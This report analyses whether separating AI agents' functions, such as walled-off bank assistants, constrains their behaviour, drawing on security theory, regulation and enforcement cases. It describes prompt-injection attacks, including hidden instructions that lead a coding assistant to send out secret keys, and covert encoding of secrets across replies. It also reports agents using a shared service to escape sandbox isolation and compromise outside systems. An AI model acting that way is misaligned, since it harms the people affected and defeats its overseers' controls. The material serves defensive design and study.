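# Does separating the functions of an AI system constrain its behaviour?

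## What does it mean to separate functions, and what can separation constrain?

Separation of functions means dividing a system into parts so that one part can reach another's data, tools or decisions only through defined routes. Banks keep the staff who advise on mergers apart from the staff who trade shares. Armed forces release secret files only to people who need them for their work, and operating systems keep each program out of the others' memory. Language models now read email, open files and make payments on people's behalf, and engineers and regulators have turned to the same method. A behavioural constraint, which is a rule about what a system may do or disclose, works only if the system follows it. Separation is attractive because it does not depend on the good behaviour of the part it confines.

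A bank might have two AI assistants. One works for the deal advisers, who know weeks in advance that a client plans to buy a listed company. It reads deal files, drafts memos and arranges meetings. The other works for the traders, summarising news and placing their orders. The bank promises its clients that deal secrets never reach the traders. These secrets are material non-public information, which means they are not yet public and would matter to an investor or move a share price. The policies, access limits and monitoring that keep them from the traders make up an information barrier, which bankers also call a Chinese wall.

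The bank is imaginary, but FINRA, the body that supervises American broker-dealers, warned firms about similar risks in December 2025. It said that AI agents may act beyond the scope and authority their users intended, and that agents working on sensitive data may disclose or misuse it. A wall between functions helps with some of these risks but not all of them.

### Actions, flows and use

At its simplest, a separation can limit which actions each assistant is able to take. If the trading assistant has no tool that opens deal files, it cannot open one. If the deal assistant has no payment tool, it cannot make payments, regardless of its training or the text it is given.

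Information flow is harder to limit. The deal assistant has to read the takeover price, but the bank wants to keep that price from reaching the trading floor by any route, including a memo in the wrong folder or a careless meeting title. Limits on who may open a file cannot ensure this. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) explains that access control restricts the release of information but not its propagation. Once a program has legitimately read a file, the file's permissions do not control where the contents go. File permissions would be sufficient only if they were granted solely to programs that never leak, and the permission system cannot identify those programs.

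A part can also misuse permissions it rightly holds. The trading assistant needs to place orders to do its job, but it can place one that is far too large, or buy for the bank's own account just before a client's big purchase. The deal assistant needs to write memos, and it can write a misleading one.

Separation can enforce limits on actions and on flows because a mechanism at a boundary can check who is making a request, what they want to do, to which object, and where the data comes from. Limits on use usually depend on other facts, such as the purpose of the request. For example, two orders for 10,000 shares of the same company may look identical at the boundary even though one fills a client's instruction and the other exploits it. The mechanism must then either refuse both, which stops the assistant from working, or allow both, which doesn't prevent the misuse.

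Many rules about use can become rules about actions if the permissions are fine enough. The bank can cap the size of an order, for example, or allow payments only to accounts that a person has approved. Such limits are worth setting wherever possible because they leave less to depend on the system's good behaviour, but they cannot remove that dependence entirely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and other institutions, discusses the obstacle. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive in the context, and formal policy languages cannot express that.

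Separation also constrains use indirectly, since a part cannot misuse information it never receives. A trading assistant that has no information about the takeover cannot trade on it. For that assistant, the bank's promise about information flows therefore serves the same purpose as a rule against insider dealing. The promise does not constrain how the takeover information is used by the deal assistant, or by a senior manager who oversees both desks and legitimately knows about the takeover. For them the bank has only rules, monitoring and penalties.

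### The guard at the door

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes protection as an impenetrable wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door and a guard who checks each visitor. The guard is called a reference monitor, a trusted mechanism that permits or refuses each request crossing a boundary. In the bank, it might be a gateway program between the assistants and the file store. When the trading assistant requests a document, the gateway identifies the requester, checks the policy and either returns the document or refuses.

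*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, had already set three requirements for such a mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, it must run on every request, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would have failed the third requirement, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test exhaustively. Anderson's general point, which applies to any barrier, is that whatever a designer exempts from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements.

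That apparatus is called the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the system to be secure. For the bank, this means the gateway, the policy it consults, the operating system beneath it and the login system that identifies each assistant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* deliberately leaves the language model out of the trusted base and assumes nothing about its behaviour. By that standard, the bank's argument for its wall should remain valid even if it replaced both assistants with worse ones. If the bank has a second language model check outgoing messages for deal secrets, that model becomes part of the trusted base, even though nobody can specify in advance which messages it will let through.

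Complete mediation requires that every request across a boundary be checked. Suppose the gateway checks every document, but both assistants also write to the firm's shared calendar, which predates the gateway. A meeting called "Board call, offer for Acme" then reveals the secret even though the gateway is working correctly. Checks can also go out of date. Saltzer and Schroeder advised suspicion of any system that saves effort by remembering the result of an earlier check. If an adviser leaves the deal team on Monday and the gateway relies on Friday's result, the adviser still has access.

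Least privilege means giving each part only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder cite the military "need-to-know" rule as an example. The deal assistant needs access only to the files for the current deal, and it does not need permission to place orders. Loose permissions have already put users of real products at risk. The coding assistant Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but its makers had exempted one command that seemed harmless. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the assistant use that command to send out a developer's secret keys.

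That case is one of eleven attacks on AI agents that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sorts by which security principles failed. Information went where it should not have gone in all eleven, while incomplete mediation played a part in only three. The cases were chosen for the paper, so these proportions are weak evidence about attacks in general. They still fit the distinction between access and flow. Checking who may open what is the more familiar practice, but it leaves many information flows unchecked.

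### Agents, tools and planted instructions

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, files or a browser. *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, quotes FINRA's definition, which is based on the ability to complete tasks autonomously for a user. This autonomy makes the bank's problem harder than setting file permissions. For example, when a trader asks the assistant to "get me ready for tomorrow's open", the assistant chooses which files to read and which services to query, and nobody has specified that sequence beforehand.

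A tool is a function that ordinary software runs at the model's request. The model only produces text. When that text names a tool and supplies its arguments (such as an address and a message), the surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result. A reference monitor can check each request before the program executes it, and a request it blocks does no harm, whatever led the model to make it.

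The context window is the text that the model has before it at any one time. It holds the bank's standing instructions, the user's question, the documents that the assistant has opened and the results of its tool calls, all as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Older computing can keep commands and data apart. Processors can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, and database queries can have fixed slots whose contents the database never treats as a command. A language model has no equivalent mechanism. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, states that "there is only ever 'next token'". A separation therefore has to run between contexts rather than inside one. If one assistant served both of the bank's desks, with deal files and traders' questions in the same window, only the model's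 own compliance would keep them apart.

Prompt injection exploits the single stream by planting instructions in material that an AI system reads and then follows. The attacker may type the instructions in directly or, more troublingly for a bank, leave them in a web page, an email or a research note that the assistant will open later. The NCSC thinks it very possible that the problem will never be fully solved. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports that the agency prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider can push into using its authority for the outsider's ends. Such a system can do damage with the permissions it already has, so the problem falls largely under use.

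An attack does not have to contain an instruction. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe a user who asks an agent to fetch a supplier's invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. An attacker has changed the account number on the invoice. The agent takes only the steps the user asked for and has permission to pay, but the money goes to the attacker. Removing the payment tool would have prevented the loss, but it would also have stopped the agent from paying the supplier. Some designers label data by how far it can be trusted and refuse payments whose details come from an untrusted document, which treats the problem as one of data flow.

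The invoice example also shows that a boundary has to block outside influence as well as keep secrets in. If the trading side can write to a document that the deal assistant will read, what it writes can steer the assistant, which has access to the deal files, even though no trader has permission to open them.

### Noninterference, and leakage in bits

The requirement that deal secrets never reach the traders has to be stated precisely before anyone can check it. The standard way to state it is as noninterference, which *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) credits to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer. One part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second later observes. Rushby's formal version compares a run on the full history of both assistants' actions with a run on the same history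 minus the deal assistant's actions. If the trading side's outputs are the same in both runs, for every possible history, the deal assistant does not interfere with the trading side.

For a single program the condition fits on a line. Let p be the public input, s the secret, and O(p, s) everything that an unauthorised observer can see. Noninterference requires that, for every p and every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂,

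O(p, s₁) = O(p, s₂).

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when the secret is the same. For random systems the requirement is that the secret makes no difference to the odds. For every possible output o,

Pr[O = o | p, s₁] = Pr[O = o | p, s₂].

This standard is strict, because a system can violate it without passing any file across the wall. Suppose the trading assistant discusses any company a trader asks about unless the bank has a live deal involving that company. The trader can infer from a refusal that there is a deal, and so which shares to buy. Sabelfeld and Myers call this an implicit flow, because the branch the program takes reveals the information. They also point out that confidentiality is a property of all the runs a system could make, so anyone verifying a wall cannot establish it from a log of even a hundred clean days.

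No bank could operate under complete noninterference, because some things have to cross between the separated sides. Compliance staff must be able to stop a trade, and deals eventually become public. Rushby extends the definition to policies under which information may pass from one side to the other only through a named intermediary. The model case is an encryption device in which message bodies may leave through the encryption unit and address headers through a bypass, and nothing may leave any other way. Rushby treats what the encryption unit and the bypass must do as a separate problem. Similarly, a bank that routes everything through its compliance desk still has to decide what the desk may let through.

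So the next thing to ask is how much gets through, and information theory supplies a unit. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, sets out the usual measure, mutual information:

I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O).

Here H(S) is the observer's initial uncertainty about the secret, in bits, and H(S | O) is the uncertainty that remains after they see the output. The difference is the number of bits leaked, and a leak of zero means noninterference. A program that publishes the last 5 bits of a random 32-bit number leaks 5 bits and leaves 27 bits of uncertainty.

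Suppose the bank now allows one exception. The trading side may put a question to the deal assistant, which must reply with one of eight fixed labels, such as "no restriction" or "refer to compliance". Each reply carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A 16-digit account number has 10¹⁶ possible values, or about 53 bits, so it cannot cross in one reply. But it can cross in 18 replies (53 / 3 ≈ 17.7) if something on the deal side, perhaps a model acting on a planted instruction, encodes the digits in its choice of labels. Limiting the size of each reply therefore does little to prevent leaks unless the number of replies is also limited.

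Deal secrets are also much shorter than account numbers. If the bank follows 500 listed companies, naming the takeover target takes about 9 bits, or three replies. Revealing whether a particular company is a takeover target takes one bit.

The kind of question also matters. Smith compares guessing a password with searching a sorted list. Suppose the offer price is one of 2,000 possible figures and the deal assistant answers only yes or no. A trader who asks "is it exactly this?" may need 1,999 questions. One who asks "is it higher than this?" needs 11, because each answer halves the range. With either question, each answer carries at most one bit.

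Smith's main objection to mutual information is that it is an average, so it can hide a substantial chance of losing the whole secret. For example, a program might hold a random 64-bit secret, print all of it one time in eight, and otherwise print a fixed value. By the standard measure, it leaks about 8 bits and keeps 56. A program that always prints the last 9 bits leaks more by this measure, though it leaves an attacker almost no chance of guessing the rest. Smith proposes instead to measure the chance that an observer guesses the secret correctly in one try. The eight-label reply also does tolerably well on this measure, since a single reply can multiply that chance by at most eight.

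All these figures cover only the label. If the deal assistant takes longer to answer when a deal is live, the delay is a covert channel, meaning a route that carries information although nobody designed it to.

### What the two sides share

One can count bits only on routes that someone has found. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism shows where to look. Every mechanism that several users share is a potential path for information between them, so designers should keep shared mechanisms to a minimum. A shared component may be a database, a memory, a cache, a processor, a supervisor or a set of model weights. To assess a claim of separation, one can list what the two sides share, then ask whether each item can carry information or authority and who checks it.

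In the bank, the calendar carries information between the two desks, an administrator's account that can edit permissions on both sides carries authority, and the manager above both desks carries both. The language model's weights can also carry information between the desks if the bank keeps training one model on both desks' conversations, but they carry nothing if the two assistants run on identical weights that never change.

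Separation can fail if engineers overlook one item on the list. In a 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents were running in separate sandboxes, which are closed environments for untrusted software, but all of them could reach a shared support service. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that the agents used this service to communicate across runs that were supposed to be isolated and to get past limits on network access, and then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker directed them. The sandboxes restricted direct connections, but the service could make requests on the agents' behalf, and nothing adequately checked those requests.

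The kind of constraint the bank has depends on what does the checking. If a gateway strips deal names from calendar entries before the trading side can read them, the calendar is part of a separation. If the deal assistant only has instructions to keep those names out of its meeting titles, the bank has a behavioural constraint at that point, even if the wall is solid everywhere else.

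## What do regulators ask for when they require a sensitive function to be isolated?

Regulators who want a sensitive function isolated can ask a firm for a design, a procedure or an outcome. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a design in which the medical part of a product is separate from the rest. American securities law requires written procedures and leaves the design to the firm. The test in European market-abuse law is the outcome, namely whether the person who decided on a trade had the inside information. Firms therefore have to prove different things under different rules, and a leak that breaches one rule may not breach another.

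### Medical devices

Many medical products have several functions, and the FDA reviews only some of them before sale. Its guidance for manufacturers, *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), defines a function as a distinct purpose of the product, so software that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed certain software functions from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA may not regulate those functions as devices, but it may assess their effect on a device function in the same product.

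The agency recommends separating the function under review from the others "to the extent possible". Its examples are logical separation, architectural separation, and code and data partitioning. For instance, a manufacturer might run a dose calculation as a separate program with its own memory and an interface that accepts only the figures it needs.

The FDA also suggests questions for finding where separation is incomplete. The table groups them by what two functions might share, with illustrations from a hypothetical phone app that calculates insulin doses and keeps a food diary.

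| Shared item | What the FDA asks | How the diary could affect the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Does the other function supply input for a critical calculation, or results that the reviewed function relies on? | A wrong carbohydrate count produces a wrong dose |
| Code | Do both functions need the same code to run properly? | An update meant for the diary changes the calculator |
| Memory and storage | Does the other function write where the reviewed function keeps its code or data? Do they share pointers (stored memory addresses)? Does sharing memory change how much the reviewed function needs? | The diary overwrites a setting without going through the calculator's normal inputs |
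| Processor | Does the other function affect processing time? Does the reviewed function need privileges to prevent delays? | The dose appears late |
| Screen | Do both functions use the same display? | A diary notification covers part of the dose |

This list is close to the inventory of shared mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle calls for, but has a different purpose. The FDA asks mainly whether the diary can affect the dose, and hardly considers whether it can access that information. The list includes a shared processor because sharing it may slow a calculation down, although it might also leak information through timing. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive and expects manufacturers to do their own risk assessments.

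Answering yes to one of these questions does not rule a product out, but the manufacturer then has to work out whether the other function affects the safety or effectiveness of the reviewed one and, if so, whether the effect could add risk or harm performance. Even if the effect is helpful, the manufacturer has to check that nothing gets worse when the other function fails. The FDA is stricter about cybersecurity, where manufacturers should assume that someone may use the other function to harm the reviewed one, deliberately or by accident.

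When a manufacturer cannot separate the functions, the FDA asks it to explain the dependencies, include them in the hazard analysis and add controls that reduce their effect. One of the FDA's examples is a phone app that detects skin cancer from photographs of moles. The app depends heavily on functions the FDA does not review, because it uses the phone's camera to take the pictures and the phone's processor to analyse them. The FDA would still review the app, including test results showing that the camera's images are good enough and that the phone has the computing power the app needs, but it would not evaluate the camera or the phone as such.

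The FDA prefers separation mainly because more separation makes it "easier … to independently review" the device function. Separation also helps manufacturers. If the diary cannot affect the dose, the manufacturer need not document the diary in its application to the FDA and can later change the diary without a new submission, provided it assesses the change and records why the dose is unaffected. But a device the FDA has cleared may then contain functions that nobody at the agency has examined, which the FDA proposes to make clear in its published summaries. The claim that those functions are harmless rests on the manufacturer's own impact assessment, which inspectors may ask to see.

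The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. It rested on a binding regulation on design validation, which the FDA has since revised. A new quality-system rule, built around the international standard ISO 13485, took effect on February 2, 2026, and the FDA has added a note to the guidance in which it tells manufacturers to check the current requirements. The note does not change the advice on separation, and the FDA still listed the 2020 document as final in August 2026.

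### Brokers, advisers and banks

Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act, in the official text on govinfo, applies to every registered broker or dealer. Each must have written procedures that are "reasonably designed" to stop the firm and the people associated with it from misusing material non-public information, and must keep those procedures in force. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act, reproduced in Justia's *Prevention of misuse of nonpublic information* (2020), puts the same duty on investment advisers in almost the same words. (Congress renumbered the brokers' provision in 2010, so older cases cite it as section 15(f).)

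Both provisions aim to prevent misuse, and an information barrier is one way for a firm to do that, though neither provision mentions a wall. Section 15(g) "does not prescribe particular procedures", as a legal commentary on JD Supra notes, although Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to require specific ones where it thinks them necessary. The section also requires firms to consider the nature of their business. A large bank can put its deal advisers and traders in different buildings with different computer systems. In a firm of ten people, one person may do both jobs, and a list of shares that nobody at the firm may trade could be more useful than a barrier.

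The "reasonably designed" standard applies to a firm's precautions, so a firm can fail it without any leak, and one leak does not prove that the precautions were unreasonable. The firm must also enforce its written policies. Christine Day reports that the broker Sidoti had barriers on paper but still violated the section because its procedures were not reasonably designed to enforce them.

The law treats a bank as a single person, so when its deal advisers learn of a takeover, the bank possesses that information, and a purchase by its trading desk can look like insider dealing. Under Article 9 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, in the original 2014 text on EUR-Lex, possessing inside information does not by itself count as using it if the bank had "adequate and effective internal arrangements". These must "effectively ensure" that neither the person who decided on the trade nor anyone else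 who may have influenced the decision had the information. The bank must also not have encouraged, induced or otherwise influenced the trader.

The imaginary bank with two assistants loses the protection if the manager above both desks knows about the takeover and may have had a say in the trade, even if the manager never mentioned the deal. The principle of least privilege also suggests that a person who supervises the traders should not receive deal files without a good reason.

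Article 9 is useful to regulators because it lets them ask whether a trader had access to inside information, which is easier to establish than whether the trader used it. Finding out why a trader bought shares means reconstructing a motive, while records and testimony can show whether the trader had the takeover file. The authority may still find insider dealing if it establishes "an illegitimate reason" for the trade, however good the barrier was.

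The article fits AI assistants less well because the people who must lack the information are "natural persons", meaning human beings. Suppose the trading assistant reads a deal file by mistake and then recommends a purchase to a trader who knows nothing about the deal. No human on the trading side has the information, so on a literal reading the bank meets the condition about knowledge. It would probably still lose the protection, because its software influenced the trader. If the assistant places the order without asking anyone, it is unclear whose knowledge counts.

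### Personal data and its purposes

The EU's Digital Markets Act uses separation to limit market power. It covers "gatekeepers", large platform companies that the European Commission has designated because businesses depend on them to reach customers. A gatekeeper may run a search engine, a messaging app and a shop, and can use data from each to strengthen the others in ways smaller competitors cannot match.

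Article 5(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a gatekeeper from combining personal data from a core platform service with personal data from its other services or from third parties. It also forbids using personal data from one service in another that the gatekeeper provides separately. The gatekeeper may not sign people in to its other services to combine their data. To sell advertising, it may not process data about people's use of third-party services that run on its platform. None of these four prohibitions applies if the user has been given a specific choice and has consented. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper may ask again for the same purpose only once a year.

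Users of a platform can consent to lift the barrier around their own data, whereas a trader at a bank cannot agree to receive deal secrets. The gatekeeper therefore needs a system that enforces the barrier for some users, lifts it for others, and restores it when someone withdraws consent. The article does not specify how to build one. The gatekeeper could keep separate databases, or label the data in a single database and check each request.

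The ban on cross-use covers only services that the company provides separately, so its reach depends on where one service ends and another begins. *Guidelines on the interplay between the DMA and the GDPR* (2025), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board and European Commission, discusses cross-use between services provided together, or in support of each other, under the heading of processing that needs no consent. A company that builds an AI assistant into its messaging app would therefore have a reason to argue that the two are one service.

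According to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*, the draft requires specific and separate consent when a gatekeeper combines data across services, including for AI training. That would extend the boundary from databases to model training. In May, Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson who expected the final version by the end of the year.

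Article 6(2) of the same act protects businesses. A gatekeeper that runs a marketplace and also sells its own products there may not use the other sellers' non-public data to compete with them. The marketplace has to process their sales data to fulfil orders, so the rule limits what the company does with data it rightly holds. The rule also covers data the company could infer from the sellers' activity, which makes it stricter than a ban on opening certain files.

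### Rules written for AI

The main American guidance on models in banking does not cover AI agents. Three federal agencies issued it on April 17, 2026, as SR 26-2, to replace most of their 2011 guidance. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes both. The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a conventional machine-learning model that estimates loan losses.

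Under the footnote, banks should choose controls for AI agents through their general risk-management practices, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that supervisors' ordinary expectations still apply. But nothing in SR 26-2 requires a bank to give its deal assistant and its trading assistant separate memory, credentials or tools.

SR 26-2 does not ask banks to isolate the models it covers, either. When several models depend on each other or rely on the same data, assumptions or methods, one error could affect all of them. SR 26-2 asks banks only to consider this combined risk, whereas the FDA would ask a manufacturer to separate such functions where possible. SR 26-2 does call for independence among people, in that objective experts with enough standing to bring about changes should challenge each model. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the bank agencies will not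 criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

In *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*, Shannon Kelly, a consultant and former senior regulator, reads the footnote as excluding only generative and agentic AI that does not produce quantitative estimates. The footnote contains no such qualification. An AI agent that forecasts credit losses would therefore fall under the guidance on Kelly's reading, but not on the footnote's plain wording.

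Kelly's proposals for AI agents are mostly about supervision. A "challenger" agent would test the main agent's decisions and could shut it off, and people could veto important decisions. These measures catch or interrupt bad decisions but don't limit what the agent can reach, as separation would. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, has proposed twelve sound practices for AI. The headings Kelly lists include data governance, human oversight and cyber risk management. Isolation is not among them, though a bank could reasonably treat it as part of managing cyber risk.

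The American agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, and more specific rules may follow. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described that request as planned in July. It also finds that approaches in different countries are diverging, so the lack of an isolation requirement in SR 26-2 is weak evidence about what supervisors elsewhere demand.

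Older rules already apply to AI systems because they don't depend on the technology used. Section 15(g) places its duty on the broker, so if the broker's AI assistants can carry deal secrets to the trading desk, procedures that cover only human staff are hard to call reasonably designed. The Digital Markets Act lists virtual assistants among the core platform services it can regulate. If one language model both calculated insulin doses and chatted about the food diary, answering the FDA's question about shared code would reveal that both functions depend on the same weights. The manufacturer could still apply for approval, but it would have to treat the chat as a possible influence on the dose.

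### Good walls that leak and bad walls that hold

The rules differ most clearly when a firm builds and runs a good barrier but something crosses it anyway, and when the barrier is poor but nothing has crossed it so far. The table shows how each rule would probably treat these two situations, based on its wording.

| Rule | Good barrier, but something crosses | Poor barrier, but nothing crosses |
|---|---|---|
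| FDA guidance | The manufacturer investigates, and must report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused | Acceptable if the manufacturer has analysed the dependencies and added controls |
| Sections 15(g) and 204A | The firm may have met its duty, though anyone who traded on the information may have broken other rules | A breach, even if nobody misused anything |
| Market Abuse Regulation, article 9 | The bank loses its protection if the information reached someone who made or may have influenced the trade | The bank has no protection, but that alone does not make its trades insider dealing |
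| Digital Markets Act, article 5(2) | A breach if the company combined or cross-used the data without consent, unless an exception applies | No breach of this article |

An outcome rule such as article 5(2) leaves the design to the firm and gives the regulator a clear test, but the regulator can act only after the data has crossed the boundary and someone has noticed. Sections 15(g) and 204A let a regulator step in earlier, but it must then judge whether the firm's precautions were reasonable, and the most readily available evidence is the firm's own paperwork. Article 9 is the most demanding of the four because it requires both good arrangements and that the trading side did not have the information. It can require this much because it offers banks a defence they want.

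None of these rules requires anything close to noninterference. The FDA allows one function to influence another if the influence does no harm, and the American finance provisions allow any flow of information that does not lead to misuse. Even article 9, which requires that the trader did not have the inside information, does not specify how much a trader may infer from hints, such as the trading assistant's refusal to discuss a company.

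## How have information barriers in finance failed in enforcement cases?

Finance rules largely let firms design their own information barriers, and large firms have arrived at similar designs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the American rules. Its *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2024), which penalised the bank, describes a typical design.

### The parts of a barrier

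Morgan Stanley divided its staff into a private side and a public side. Private-side staff routinely receive material non-public information, for instance when helping clients raise money or sell large stakes. Public-side staff trade for the bank and its customers. The barrier between them was meant to let the public side keep trading a company's shares while the private side held secrets about that company.

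Information barriers rely partly on separate premises and access rights. Private-side staff sit apart from traders, whose accounts should not open deal files. Some judges have wanted more separation. Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999) reported that a British ruling called for physically separate departments, including separate dining areas.

The bank's procedures also required employees who received inside information to log it with a Control Group in the compliance department. The company concerned would then generally go on a watch list, which let the bank and its employees keep trading in it while compliance staff monitored the trades. Many firms also keep a restricted list, which bans trading in a company altogether. A ban is safer in one way, but traders have to know about it, and they can infer from a new name on the list that something is about to happen. A watch list avoids this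 problem as long as compliance staff keep it secret.

Sometimes the private side needs a trader's help, usually to judge a price. The bank then brings the trader "over the wall" through a formal procedure. After that, the trader may not deal in the security or related ones, encourage anyone else to do so, or pass the information on.

Compliance staff hold the watch list and review trades, so they see both sides of the barrier. They are a shared component that the firm has chosen to trust. They are also the closest thing the barrier has to a reference monitor, but their surveillance flags a trade only after someone has made it. Nothing prevents colleagues on opposite sides of the barrier from sharing information in a lift.

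### Virtu's database

Virtu Americas, a broker, ran two businesses that it described as walled off from each other. One executed orders for large institutions, usually for a commission, and the other traded with the firm's own money. Records of the institutions' completed trades would be valuable to the firm's own traders. The SEC explained, in a passage quoted by the law firm Katten, that a large order may go through in pieces over several days, so the completed pieces hint at those still to come. A trader who saw the records could buy ahead of the customer.

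In September 2023 the SEC sued Virtu Americas and its parent, Virtu Financial (SEC, 2023). It alleged that from January 2018 to early April 2019 practically anyone at the broker and its affiliates, including the firm's own traders, could use two widely known and often shared generic logins to open a database of all completed customer trades. Each record showed the customer's name, the security, the price, the volume and whether the customer was buying or selling.

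A reference monitor can apply a policy only if it can identify who made each request. With a shared password, the database could not distinguish a trader from a back-office clerk, even if it checked the password on every request. The imaginary bank's gateway would fail in the same way if both AI assistants logged in under one account.

Shared logins also make later investigation harder. Sidley's *US SEC Files Litigated Charges Against Broker-Dealer and Parent for Misleading Disclosures* (2023) reports the allegation that Virtu Americas did not know which employees were using the database, so it could not test for misuse. According to Investment Executive's account of the complaint, the firm could not determine whether its traders had used the data.

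Meanwhile, according to the SEC, Virtu was assuring customers that the data was safe. Sidley reports that the alleged assurances appeared in presentations, a customer letter, a press release and answers to questionnaires that customers used to vet the firm. Constantine Cannon's *Virtu Agrees to Pay $2.5M to Settle SEC Lawsuit Concerning Customer Data* (2025) quotes the phrase "systemic separation between business groups" from the amended complaint. The SEC charged Virtu over both these statements and the weak controls.

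Virtu Financial (2023) gave a different account, saying that the wider access was temporary and coincided with moving records from KCG, a firm it had recently bought, into a single back-office database. Virtu said that it had found the problem itself, tightened the controls, and told the SEC during a routine examination in 2019, and that other controls had reduced the risk in the meantime. It called the access "hypothetical" and said that none of the more than 30,000 documents it had supplied indicated improper use. It also suggested that the SEC was reacting to Virtu's public criticism of the SEC's proposed market rules. However, Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025) reports that the SEC alleged Virtu had identified the deficiencies in August 2018 but did not fix them until April 2019.

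The SEC never alleged that a trader had looked at the data improperly, so Virtu was right on that point. But if the allegation about the logins is correct, the absence of evidence does little to show that no trader did, because even a complete log would have shown only the same two usernames.

Virtu asked the court to dismiss the case because the SEC had alleged no actual access or misuse (Corso, 2023, *Virtu Attacks SEC's 'Hypothetical' Information Security Suit*). In August 2024 the judge declined to trim the suit. The judge wanted the two sides to exchange evidence on whether the safeguards were reasonable (Scharf, 2024, *Virtu Financial Can't Cut Down SEC's Information Security Suit*).

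The case ended without a trial. The SEC (2025) announced in December 2025 that Virtu Americas, without admitting or denying the allegations, would pay $2.5 million and accept an injunction against violating section 15(g), which requires reasonable procedures against misuse. The SEC agreed to drop all its other claims permanently, including those about misleading customers and the whole case against the parent company. Both companies also waived findings of fact, according to the judgment quoted in NYU Law's *KCG Americas LLC*. As a result, no court has decided whether the database was as open as the SEC said.

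### People who were entitled to know

The leak at Morgan Stanley began with people who were authorised to have the information. The bank's syndicate desk bought large blocks of shares from investors such as private equity firms and tried to resell them the same day. A seller would ask several banks to bid in confidence, because news of a big sale tends to push the price down. The winning bank bought at a discount and kept the difference when it resold the shares, but bore the loss if the price fell first.

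The SEC found that from at least June 2018 to August 2021, the head of the Morgan Stanley desk and a senior colleague told favoured investors about upcoming block sales. Those investors sold the stock short, meaning they sold borrowed shares they would later have to replace. If Morgan Stanley won the block, the investors took part of it to replace the borrowed shares. This gave the bank a ready buyer, so it could bid more aggressively with less risk.

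In one sale, an investment manager emailed Morgan Stanley at 1:35 pm on March 19, 2019 about selling up to 43 million shares of Invitation Homes, a property company, and thanked the head of the desk for keeping the discussion confidential. In the same minute, the head of the desk phoned a portfolio manager at a hedge fund. The fund sold short about $22.2 million of the stock before the bids were due. The share price ended the day 1.3% below its level when the short selling began, a fall worth about $13 million on 43 million shares. The SEC did not say how much of the fall the fund had caused. Morgan Stanley won the bidding, allotted the fund 2.5 million shares and made about $3.4 million.

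Restricting access would not have prevented this, because the desk had to know about a block to price it. The bank's policy already listed disclosing a seller's details to a potential buyer as an example of a forbidden communication. Staff certified every year that they complied with the bank's code of conduct, which included that policy, and both men received annual training on it.

### An exception that became routine

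Morgan Stanley also applied its internal wall inconsistently. Its syndicate desk often consulted public-side traders about prices. For shares to be sold under a registration statement filed with the SEC, the desk first brought the traders over the wall, which restricted their trading in the stock. It typically did not do this for blocks sold under an exemption from registration, so the traders could discuss a coming sale and still trade the stock. The bank's procedures also did not require it to put those stocks on its watch list, although it often did.

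The public side sold some of the same stocks short while the desk was negotiating with sellers. Surveillance flagged some of these trades, but the bank did not review the alerts properly. In February 2021, for example, traders built up a short position over the two days before a block sale. Almost a year later, a reviewer decided that nobody could have traded on inside information during market hours because the sale took place overnight. But the negotiations were themselves inside information, and they had been under way on both days.

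The SEC did not find that the public-side traders had used what they were told. It said in its announcement that Morgan Stanley could not adequately scrutinise whether they had, because the bank had failed to enforce the barrier (SEC, 2024). The problem resembles Virtu's missing records, except that Morgan Stanley knew who had made the trades but had no reliable record of who had learned about each sale and when.

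Morgan Stanley paid more than $249 million in total. In a parallel agreement with prosecutors, it acknowledged facts amounting to fraud over the leaks to investors. The SEC found in a settled order that the firm had failed to enforce its internal barrier, but no court has tested that finding.

### Procedures that missed the risk

When a company is struggling to pay its debts, large lenders often form a committee to negotiate with it. Committee members may learn things the market does not know, and many of them also trade the company's bonds. In September 2024 Marathon, an investment adviser that managed over $25 billion, paid $1.5 million because its procedures did not address the risk of trading on information learned through such committees.

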